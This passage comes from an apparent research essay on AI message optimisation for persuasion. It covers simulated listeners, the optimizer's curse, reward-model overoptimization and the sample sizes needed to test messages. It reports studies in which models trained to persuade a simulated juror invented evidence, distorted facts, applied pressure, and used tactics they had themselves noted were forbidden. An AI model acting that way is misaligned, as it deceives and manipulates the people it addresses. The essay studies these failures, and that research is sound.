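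Making the simulation more lifelike often made its predictions of an intervention's effects less accurate. Before an experiment, researchers don't know the effects, so they can only choose instructions that reproduce ordinary answers well. Li and Ji chose theirs this way, using people who had received no intervention. The most lifelike method gave the model the real answers of six similar people. It reduced the error in individual answers for all three models, but increased the error in predicted effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, the error in predicted effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

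Another method had the model infer a person's values and beliefs before predicting their answer. This reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations. But it didn't consistently improve predictions of individual answers, so a researcher who checked only those could easily have rejected the method.

Li and Ji suggest that the models overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11 among participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of three interventions, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the predictions about tree planting followed no consistent pattern. A persuader relying on such a model might choose a message that wins agreement without changing what people do.

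But this can't be the whole explanation. The method that reasoned from values predicted effects best, although it raised the correlation between belief and tree planting to 0.75, even further from the human figure.

These results are compatible with GPT-4's correlation of 0.85. Li and Ji used small models, covered 62 countries and measured the size of the errors, while the earlier study tested how well GPT-4 ordered effects in American surveys. Large errors in size are a serious problem for someone who needs to know how much a campaign will achieve, but they matter less to someone deciding which message to try first, as long as the order is roughly right. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas before testing them on people, and a persuader could do the same.

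### Training on what people did

A model may predict the effects of messages better if it is trained on measured effects. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used the records of Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers between 2013 and 2015. They compared headlines shown with the same image and introduction, so apart from chance, any difference in clicks came from the headline. They trained models on tests from before October 2014, then had the models pick the winner in 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests.

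To compare the results with the best-of-k formula, each score can be turned into a rough correlation. If a predictor's scores and the true effects are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the chance that it ranks a random pair correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| Predictor | Pairs ranked correctly | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, only asked | 53.7% | 0.12 |
| Simple word-frequency classifier, trained on clicks | 69.4% | 0.57 |
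| Claude Opus 5.5, only asked | 72.1% | 0.64 |
| 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained on clicks | 83.2% | 0.86 |
| The same 8-billion-parameter model, trained on clicks | 86.5% | 0.91 |

The correlations in the last column are higher than they would be for headlines in general, because the test used only pairs with clearly different click rates. When the trained 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the most-clicked of all the headlines tested for an article, usually about four, it was right 46% of the time.

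Training still made a large difference. Before it, the 8-billion-parameter model did little better than chance. Giving a model examples in the prompt was no substitute, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 71.2% of the pairs right after seeing the ten most similar pairs with their answers. Opus 5.5 did beat the untrained small model, which supports the prediction premise. But a small model trained on the right data beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points, so a persuader might gain more from records of past experiments than from a more capable general model.

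Headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one, and the untrained models got this wrong. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model chose headlines with question marks more often, and Opus 5.5's choices reflected less than half of their disadvantage. After training on clicks, the small model's choices reflected the disadvantage almost exactly.

The benefit of training depended on the behaviour being predicted. On 200 new short videos, a trained model that also had information from the video frames picked the one with more likes 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Sonnet. But when both models had a reader's past clicks, Sonnet predicted news clicks as well as the trained model. Neither model was much use for predicting watch time from a video's text alone. The video and news data didn't come from randomised tests, so they are weaker evidence about effects than the headline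 data.

A click also doesn't show that someone's beliefs have changed. People click on headlines they dislike, and they may reject everything in the article they open.

### Simulated listeners that change their minds

Records of changed beliefs are much scarcer than records of clicks, so some researchers build a theory of belief change into the simulated listener. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models play the court in real trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They instructed the models to update their beliefs by particular formulas. In Grether's model, for example,

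new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. If α and β are both 1, this is the correct rule of probability. If β is below 1, the listener reacts too weakly to evidence.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, a guilty result from the prosecutor's imprecise test makes the judge 50% sure of guilt, just enough to convict. If she underreacts to evidence, with β at 0.5, the same result leaves her about 40% sure, and she acquits everyone. The prosecutor needs to know how strongly she reacts to evidence and can't infer this from her starting belief.

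Large models mostly followed such formulas when instructed, and small ones needed training. Cheng and colleagues also estimated α and β from the verdicts in 446 court sessions. Given these estimates, stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5% to 9% more often than when given a description of a judge's persona. Matching verdicts tests only how well a model predicts responses. In an experiment closer to persuasion, Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade a mixture of simulated courts. These models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on courts that followed the correct rule, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. The gain may not carry over to human listeners.

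Moore and colleagues asked people for their belief after every message from an AI persuader. They found that the choice of simulated listener can determine which persuader looks best. They compared an ordinary language model playing the listener with one that tracked a network of related beliefs and updated it after each message. On one proposition, they checked how closely each listener reproduced particular people's beliefs and the changes in them. The average errors were almost the same, about 0.145 for the ordinary listener and 0.143 for the network, on a scale from 0 to 1.

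They then tried a persuader that only repeated, in every message, that the proposition was true or that it was false. This moved the ordinary simulated listener more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved its belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 1. Compared with five leading language models, repetition ranked second with the ordinary listener and last with the belief network. The people in the study talked only to GPT-5, so the study didn't directly measure how repetition would have worked on them. But if repetition is as weak as it seems, a system that used the ordinary listener to choose its messages would have learned a very bad strategy.

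### Knowing a mind and planning to change it

Knowing what someone believes and wants doesn't tell a persuader what to say. Psychologists call the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child passes by predicting that Sally will look in the basket. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that a child could pass by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The child also only watches Sally and never has to change what she believes.

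In the game MindGames, the player has to make a listener switch to a particular proposal by revealing some true facts and withholding others. The listener is a simple program that picks the best of three proposals based on its information and preferences. Suppose the player wants it to pick proposal A, but it currently favors C, and its preferences count against fast AI development. The player can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the player also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, which the program is set to favor, the listener picks B. In one version of the game the player can see the listener's information and preferences, while in the other the player has to ask about them.

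When players could see this information, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When players had to ask for it, people won 29%, 11 points more than o1-preview. The model failed largely because it asked too little and revealed too much. It disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. When Moore and colleagues made it choose explicitly between asking and revealing on every turn, it won 80% of its games, though the sample was only 20. So o1-preview could plan well when given a description of the listener, but it seldom tried to get one. A developer could fix that weakness fairly easily, so it offers people little lasting protection.

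A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap with OpenAI's later model o3. It won 65% of games against the program when it could see the listener's knowledge and values, but only 6% when it had to ask. The researchers then used human listeners, who judged the proposals by their own values. Without information about these listeners, o3 won 43% of games and human persuaders won 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the persuaders could see the listeners' answers to related survey questions, o3 won 94% and people won 54%, though o3 played only 18 such games. o3 asked human listeners even fewer questions than it had asked the program. A model that is poor at finding out what someone thinks can therefore still be good at persuading them, as long as they respond to things other than carefully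 selected facts.

### How good a listener model the argument needs

None of these studies comes close to showing that a model can predict one person's response to unfamiliar messages as accurately as the strong conclusion requires. The model would also have to predict the size of each message's effect, because even the best of many messages may be far too weak to change the person's mind.

The weak conclusion requires only that a listener model put messages for the same audience in roughly the right order, even if it gets everyone's attitude wrong and exaggerates every effect. The headline models do this for clicks. GPT-4's forecasts are encouraging for beliefs, but GPT-4 was forecasting effects across many different experiments, not across drafts of one message.

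The most direct test would have a model write 12 drafts and choose one, then compare people who read its choice with people who read a draft picked at random. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best-of-k formula predicts a gain of 3.26ρ percentage points, where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and the true effects. Dividing the measured gain by 3.26 would therefore give ρ for the kind of drafts the model has to choose between.

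Repeating the test with 1,000 drafts would show whether the ranking also holds among the highest scores. If the effects follow a bell curve, the gain should roughly double, whatever the value of ρ. A much smaller increase would suggest that the model's highest scores are its least reliable.

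## What happens when a search exploits errors in the model

A message can score high because it works or because the listener model overrates it. The highest score out of a thousand usually reflects both, so it is usually too high. A commenter under *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares this to builders bidding for a contract. Even if their cost estimates are right on average, the lowest bid probably comes from someone who underestimated the cost and will lose money on the job. The term "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

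### How far the best score overstates the gain

Suppose each draft's score is its true effect plus an error. The true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the errors follow a separate bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The system scores k drafts and sends the one with the highest score.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²). The highest of them is on average e(k) standard deviations above the mean, where e(k) is the expected largest of k standard normal draws. The winner's apparent gain over an average draft is therefore √(σ² + τ²) × e(k).
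2. True effects account for σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the variance in scores. On average, the same share of any draft's lead is real.
3. Multiplying the two gives the winner's real gain, σ²/√(σ² + τ²) × e(k).

The real gain is still ρσe(k), as in the best-of-k formula, because ρ here equals σ/√(σ² + τ²). That formula does not give the apparent gain. If σ is 2 pp and τ is 4 pp, the best of 1,000 drafts appears to gain 14.5 pp but actually gains 2.9 pp.

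| Drafts | Apparent gain | Real gain | Real gain with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.3 pp | 1.5 pp | 3.3 pp |
| 1,000 | 14.5 pp | 2.9 pp | 6.5 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 21.7 pp | 4.3 pp | 9.7 pp |

The optimizer's curse is worst when the options are nearly equal. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen option is on average 0.85 too high. If each option is better than the next by 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, and if the gap is 3, it is only 0.07. A persuader choosing among polished drafts of one appeal is close to the case of equal options.

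A persuader who knows σ and τ can correct the forecast. In the example, only a fifth of any lead is real, so dividing every lead by five reduces the forecast for the best of 1,000 drafts from 14.5 pp to the correct 2.9 pp. But the drafts stay in the same order, so the system sends the same message and still misses the 3.6 pp that a perfect model would have added. *The optimizer's curse* therefore describes the curse as an overly optimistic forecast, not a bad decision.

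Discounting can improve the choice if the model is more accurate about some drafts than others. Suppose a familiar appeal scores 6 pp above average with a typical error of 1 pp, and a strange one scores 12 pp above average with a typical error of 4 pp. With σ still at 2 pp, the familiar appeal's true advantage is on average four-fifths of its predicted advantage, or 4.8 pp, while the strange one's is only a fifth, or 2.4 pp. The familiar appeal is the better choice, although its predicted advantage is half as large.

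A bad forecast can also do harm. An AI considering whether to approach the head of an AI company might do better to stay quiet than to try and fail, but it will try too often if its search trusts the highest score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a similar problem in a system that accepts a change only if it appears to help. Suppose a message would really lower support by 2 points, and its score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The score comes out positive only 16% of the time, but in those cases it is about 3 points too high on average, so the message appears to raise support by about 1 point when it would actually lower it by 2.

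### When a few errors are enormous

If the model's errors follow a bell curve, searching more drafts always brings at least a small real gain in persuasion. But more drafts can make the chosen message less persuasive when the errors have thick tails, meaning that a few messages get scores that are far too high.

Suppose a model scores 999 drafts in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the other so badly that its score beats every accurate one. The overrated drafts are no better than average, and σ is 2 pp. Choosing the best of 12 drafts gains about 3.2 pp, and the best of 100 about 4.5 pp. With the same model and 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and the expected gain falls to about 2.4 pp. With 10,000, the system almost certainly sends an overrated draft and gains next to nothing.

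Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If the errors are independent of the true effects and have much thicker tails, then as a search demands higher scores, the average true effect of the messages that pass falls back to that of an ordinary message. For example, a score of 50 could come from an effect of 25 and an error of 25, or from an ordinary effect and an error of nearly 50. With thick-tailed errors, the second is far more common. If the errors' tails are thin enough, a higher score still means a better message.

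Kwa and colleagues point out that bounded scores rule out the most extreme version of this problem. Predicted effects are bounded, since they can't exceed 100 percentage points, but real effects are around 8 points, so an error of 50 points would still be much larger than the real effect.

They also tested two reward models, which are trained to score outputs. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Even with thin tails, search can still exploit the errors if they depend on how good the output is. In one of their examples, the errors are large only for middling outputs, so middling outputs end up with all the highest scores. A listener model could have this problem if it judged clearly good and clearly bad appeals well but was erratic about the rest.

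### What happened to reward models

Chatbot developers met the problem before anyone applied it to persuasion. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer pushes this too far. Human labels were too expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of people and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they searched harder for answers that a small model scored highly, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-k selection, the large model's score followed the curve

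R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Bigger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

Errors like those in the table can't explain the fall, because the real gains in the table only rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

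*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of training data to the analysis. It proves that if a proxy learns from M comparisons between responses, and the responses' true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no amount of search can gain more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The proof assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, which is too pessimistic for a listener model that has learned something general about people. But the paper also reports experiments with real proxies, trained on that range of data and tested on new prompts, in which the best achievable gain grew at about the slow rate the theory predicts.

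A predictor's accuracy on a fixed test may not show how well it stands up to a search. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used those judges to train models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered without reasoning produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 with further training. The ratings came from a larger model, not from human readers.

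*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a starker case, in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on data from a randomised experiment, but the option it ranks highest has no benefit. The search had picked an option from a region where the data were sparse. The headline models that ranked 86.5% of pairs correctly may have the same weakness. They were tested on headlines that editors had written for readers, and nobody had searched for headlines that would score well on the models.

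### Training a model to persuade a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this kind of pressure affects a model trained to persuade by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The model played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey and was rewarded for how far it moved a juror towards conviction.

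The juror was itself a language model. The study therefore shows what optimising for belief change produces, and not that people would be moved.

Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor could see but the juror could not. The prosecutor had instructions to be honest about what it presented. It had three turns, and after each one the juror reported a probability of guilt. A "neutral" juror started at 50% and a "stubborn" one at 10%. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100, mainly using models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

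Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points, and the larger one raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, from 10% to about 96%.

The models also fabricated more. Against the stubborn juror, they went from about one invented claim per case to more than six. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model used false information in nearly every case with the stubborn juror and in 73% of cases with the neutral one. It also distorted real evidence more often and increasingly told the juror what to believe. In one case, about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, it invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house, although the court records end in 1913, before video surveillance existed.

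The juror had no way to catch this, because it had been told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that anything the prosecutor revealed was true. A human juror would presumably have questioned the video. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knew how many defendants were guilty and how the prosecutor chose what to report, so her belief could not have risen like this on average. This juror badly misjudged the prosecutor, and training exploited that mistake.

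The reward did not distinguish between lying and other tactics, and both worked. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 transcripts, adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the model's instructions. The tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts included misrepresentation, false information and pressure to adopt a stated belief, but also logical argument and *anchoring*, the use of an early piece of information as a reference point.

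The trained models also fabricated substantially more in two settings that were not part of the training. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. The 8-billion-parameter model more than doubled its number of fabrications.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims alongside the real evidence and asked whether the claims were true. The claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the models had also become worse at recognising them. They did worse when the judge interrupted the trial to ask than when they were asked outside the role. This seems to fit Marcia Baron's point that manipulators need not be aware of what they are doing.

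### Attempts to keep the persuader honest

Before any reinforcement learning, listing permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions reduced the number of forbidden tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training the models beforehand on honest example arguments reduced the number further, for a total reduction of 45% in the smaller model when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the examples. But these benefits faded once the models were rewarded only for changing beliefs. In some transcripts, a model correctly noted in its reasoning which tactics were forbidden and then used them.

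A penalty for each forbidden tactic worked better. After 200 steps, it had reduced the number of forbidden tactics by about 55% in both models, or by 72% and 60% when combined with the GPT-5.4-mini examples. The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. With the penalty but no examples, their effect on the juror rose by only about 25% during training, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one when they were trained on belief change alone. Most of the improvement in honesty came from less coercion, and distortion was harder to remove.

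Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at it and barely changed how they argued.

A single language model counted the forbidden tactics, set the penalties and played the juror, so the penalised models could have learned to use forbidden tactics that it didn't detect. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts 95% of the time, but they checked only 30 transcripts and saw its verdicts before giving their own.

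### Whether the gains carry over to people

Training a model to persuade simulated listeners sometimes makes it more persuasive to people too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models on the choices of 20 simulated customers, each of whom picked between two sales pitches for the same product. Simulated customers then preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's about 56% of the time, and people did so at about the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Models have also become less accurate in experiments that trained them to persuade people.

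Under the theory, a proxy's errors should matter least when the search is small, and choosing between two pitches is a very small search. El and Zou's participants also said only which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found no measurable benefit from further optimisation in a study where 835 people read short political texts. Training a model on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more effective than those of the same model trained only on conspiracy material. A final round, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added 0.03. This round used ratings from people instead of a simulated listener, so a faulty simulation can't explain why it added so little.

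### Replies: several models, familiar messages and checks on people

A persuader can limit the effect of model errors by averaging the scores of several listener models, known as an *ensemble*. With σ at 2 pp and 1,000 drafts, a search using a single model with errors of 4 pp gains 2.9 pp. Averaging four such models whose errors are unrelated halves the typical error and raises the gain to 4.6 pp. But if half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the gain with four models is only 3.5 pp, and adding more models can't raise it above 3.7 pp. A more cautious option is to score each draft by the least favourable model, which helps when one model overrates a draft but not when they all do.

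Simulated listeners seem to make the same mistakes as one another. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds them wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than real customers. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15% of people's. *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on training simulated users, warns that simulators from different model families may have the same biases. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) finds that a persuader trained on one simulated listener also worked on others. This result is hard to interpret, because the persuader may have learned something general about persuasion or how to exploit a weakness that language models have in common.

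A system can also restrict its search to messages that resemble familiar ones, where the listener model has plenty of data. In the example with one wildly overrated draft in 1,000, stopping at about 100 drafts would have avoided most of the damage. Developers often do something similar by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping early, limiting the damage but not raising the best score the search could reach at a given distance from that behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail if the errors have thick tails. A model can then raise its average score without limit, while hardly departing from its usual behaviour, by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. The outputs need not be any better.

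The strong conclusion depends on unfamiliar messages, and the model has the least data about those. Keeping the search near familiar messages therefore doesn't support it. The weak conclusion is easier to defend, because a modest search among ordinary drafts can still find a somewhat better one.

The most effective protection is to check the model against people. Suppose the system could learn the exact true effects of the 20 highest-scoring drafts out of 1,000. With σ at 2 pp and τ at 4 pp, sending the best of the 20 gains about 5.5 pp, compared with 2.9 pp for sending the top-scoring draft and 6.5 pp with a perfect model. Testing 2% of the drafts therefore recovers most of the gain lost to the model's errors. The system can also retrain the model on the results. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining on fresh labels at regular intervals should raise the large model's final score,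 by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing returns from repeated retraining.

Such checks cost money and need many listeners, so they suit a campaign much better than an attempt to persuade one executive, who would remember each draft when hearing the next. Tests on real people also contain chance errors, so the winning draft will look better than it is until the persuader tests it again on new people.

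## Learning from weak and noisy feedback

Testing messages on more people reduces chance errors, but only slowly, because people differ from one another far more than most messages change them. In the town voting on a tram line, one leaflet raises support by 1 point more than the other, while residents' support has a standard deviation of 25 points. If the campaign gives each leaflet to 100 residents, the worse leaflet's readers will show higher average support 39% of the time, only because they happened to like trams more to begin with.

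### How many people a comparison needs

If n people read each message and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a typical chance error, or *standard error*, of σ√(2/n). By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when the messages work equally well. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

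n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

The tram campaign therefore needs about 9,800 people per leaflet, which may be more than live in the town.

The campaign can reduce n, the number of people it needs per leaflet, by asking people for their opinion before they read anything. If the answers before and after reading have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first answer multiplies n by 1 − r². The campaign then needs about 1,900 people per leaflet if the correlation is 0.9, but still needs about 7,400 if it is 0.5.

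| Difference between messages | People per message | With an earlier answer (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 75 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 points | 39,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.1 points | 980,000 | 186,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, and real differences can be very small. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the true effects of two randomly chosen presidential advertisements differ by about a third of a point. Even if viewers' answers had a standard deviation of only 25 points, a reliable comparison would take about 88,000 viewers for each advertisement, while the campaigns used an average of 717.

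Large differences are much easier to detect. If one message moved people by 40 points and an ordinary one by 8, about ten people per message would be enough to tell them apart. Noise therefore gives little protection against an extraordinary message once somebody tests it. But if only one draft in 100,000 were that good, testing each draft on ten people would take about a million people.

The formula also sets a higher standard than a persuader needs. A campaign can send whichever message did best in the test and accept some mistakes, without the confidence a scientist would want that the message is better. Suppose the true effects of the drafts have a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing each draft on 52 people gives results that correlate at 0.5 with the true effects, which is enough to get half the gain of a perfect predictor. Testing each on about 670 people raises the correlation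 to 0.9. If the true effects vary as little as those of the presidential advertisements, reaching the same two correlations takes about 2,300 and 30,000 people per draft.

### Dropping weak messages early

A campaign can also save trials by giving fewer people the messages that are doing badly. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. One common method, *Thompson sampling*, starts by testing all the messages equally. After each batch of people, it calculates the probability that each message is the best and divides the next batch accordingly. For example, a message with a 60% chance goes to about 60% of the next batch.

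Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, compared Thompson sampling with a fixed test in three situations, simulating each 10,000 times. Each simulation tested nine messages on 1,000 people, in ten batches of 100. The table shows how often each method picked the best message.

| Share of people each message persuades | Fixed test | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
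| One message 20%, eight messages 10% | 90.9% | 96.8% |
| One 20%, one 18%, seven 10% | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| One 11%, eight 10% | 18.0% | 19.3% |

In the last situation, a random pick would be right 11% of the time, so neither method learned much.

They found a similar contrast when they asked 1,000 online workers to judge proposals for ballot measures. Among eight versions of a law against compulsory union membership, one that opened with the right to "life, liberty or property" soon took the lead and ended with a 91% probability of being the best. Among ten versions of a minimum-wage proposal, the leader ended with only a 22% probability. In simulations based on the minimum-wage results, Thompson sampling found the best version 47% of the time and a fixed test found it 36.5% of the time. *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design* corrects the second figure from 37%.

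There is a limit to what any such method can save. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) gives the minimum number of trials needed to find the best message with an error probability of at most ε:

trials ≥ c × (1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + …) × log(1/ε)

Here c is a constant, and each Δ is the gap between the best message and one of the others. Suppose a campaign has 20 messages. One trails the best by 1 point, and the other 18 trail it by 5. A fixed test shows every message to as many people as it takes to tell the top two apart. An adaptive test can drop each of the 18 after showing it to about a twenty-fifth as many people, so it needs roughly a seventh as many in total. It must still show the top two to the full number, and if all the messages were within a point of the best, the campaign would save almost nothing.

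The right method also depends on what the persuader wants from the test. Thompson sampling gives most people the message that is currently ahead, which suits a campaign that wants to persuade as many people as possible while it learns. However, it hardly tests the second-best message, so it is slow to find out which of the two is better. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) proposes splitting the trials between the message most likely to be the best and the next most likely. That would suit a persuader who is testing messages on ordinary people before a single attempt to persuade someone important.

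### What advertisers and campaign professionals have learned

Many large companies don't know whether their advertising pays, even with millions of customers to learn from. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with major American retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of online advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to break even could have lost half its cost or made a 50% profit.

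*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), a draft of the same article, works through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Customers spend an average of $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If half of each sale is profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. An experiment with 2 million people would detect this increase about 95% of the time, but one with 200,000 would detect it 26% of the time.

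That experiment only compares advertising with no advertising. Suppose the company wants to choose between two advertisements, one returning 25% and the other 10%. Their effects on sales differ by about 4 cents per person, so a reliable comparison would require about 50 million people per advertisement, according to the sample-size formula.

Ordinary sales records can't replace an experiment, because companies show advertisements to people who are already likely to buy. In another of the draft's examples, an advertisement costs half a cent per viewer and each extra sale earns $30, so it breaks even by winning over one viewer in 6,000. If its viewers were 10 percentage points more likely to buy than other people before seeing it, that difference would be 600 times the advertisement's effect.

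Stated opinions are much less noisy than sales. A one-point shift in support for the tram is 4% of a standard deviation, while a 35-cent change in sales is less than 0.5%, so detecting the change in sales takes about 73 times as many people. Lewis and Rao's estimates of the return became more precise when a company spent more per person, because a larger effect is easier to detect when the noise is the same. For the same reason, an hour with a chatbot should be easier to evaluate than a banner advertisement.

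Political professionals don't seem to have learned much from experience either. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 real messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople greatly overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Experience and expertise on an issue made no meaningful difference, although 91% of the practitioners worked directly on messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

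The experiment collected 67,215 responses, or fewer than 400 per message, so the measured effects are quite noisy, and even an excellent forecaster could not have matched them closely. Experts have also done better in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated them. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* (2024) found that practitioners were better than academics at identifying the most effective interventions, while academics were better at identifying the least effective.

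A political consultant rarely learns how well a single message worked. The consultant learns who won the election, but that also depended on the economy, the candidates and hundreds of other messages. So the practitioners' poor predictions are evidence that people learn little without experiments, but weaker evidence of what a system with experimental data could learn. Kalla and Broockman report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that a canvassing organisation in one state used early field experiments to decide whom to visit. It gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls, past experience and intuition.

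### Answers that measure the wrong thing

A larger sample doesn't help if the feedback measures something other than persuasion. The easiest feedback for a chatbot to collect is whether people like its messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research in which liking a message and being persuaded by it often went together, but making people like a message more did not necessarily change their attitudes. A system that learned from approval might become more pleasant to talk to without becoming more persuasive.

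Asking people what they believe is better, but they may answer out of politeness or say what they think the questioner wants to hear. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that some professed beliefs mainly signal group membership. Someone may repeat an absurd story about a rival party to show loyalty, without acting as if it were true. Barnes expects such beliefs to be easier to change and less consequential. A system that searched for the largest change in survey answers could therefore concentrate on the beliefs that matter least.

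Survey answers may still be a good guide to which messages will change behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues cite research by O'Keefe in which the messages that did best in surveys usually also changed behaviour the most. This can be true even if attitudes poorly predict what any one person will do, as with the weak link between climate beliefs and tree planting. If a message raises everyone's support a little and some of them act on it, it will do better on both measures.

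Immediate answers can also mislead if some messages' effects fade faster than others. Suppose message A moves people 6 points and loses half its effect every week, while message B moves them 4 points and loses a tenth. A test right after reading favours A. A week later B is ahead by 3.6 points to 3, and after four weeks by 2.6 to 0.4. Hewitt and colleagues found little evidence on how much messages differ in how fast their effects fade.

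If the effects of all messages fade at the same rate, an immediate test ranks the messages correctly, but it doesn't show how much persuasion will remain. Measuring that takes a follow-up survey with more people. If every effect has halved by then, the differences between messages have halved too, and detecting them takes four times as many people. Some of the original participants will also ignore the survey. Persuasion by AI doesn't always fade quickly. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which the effects of conversations with a language model lasted for weeks.

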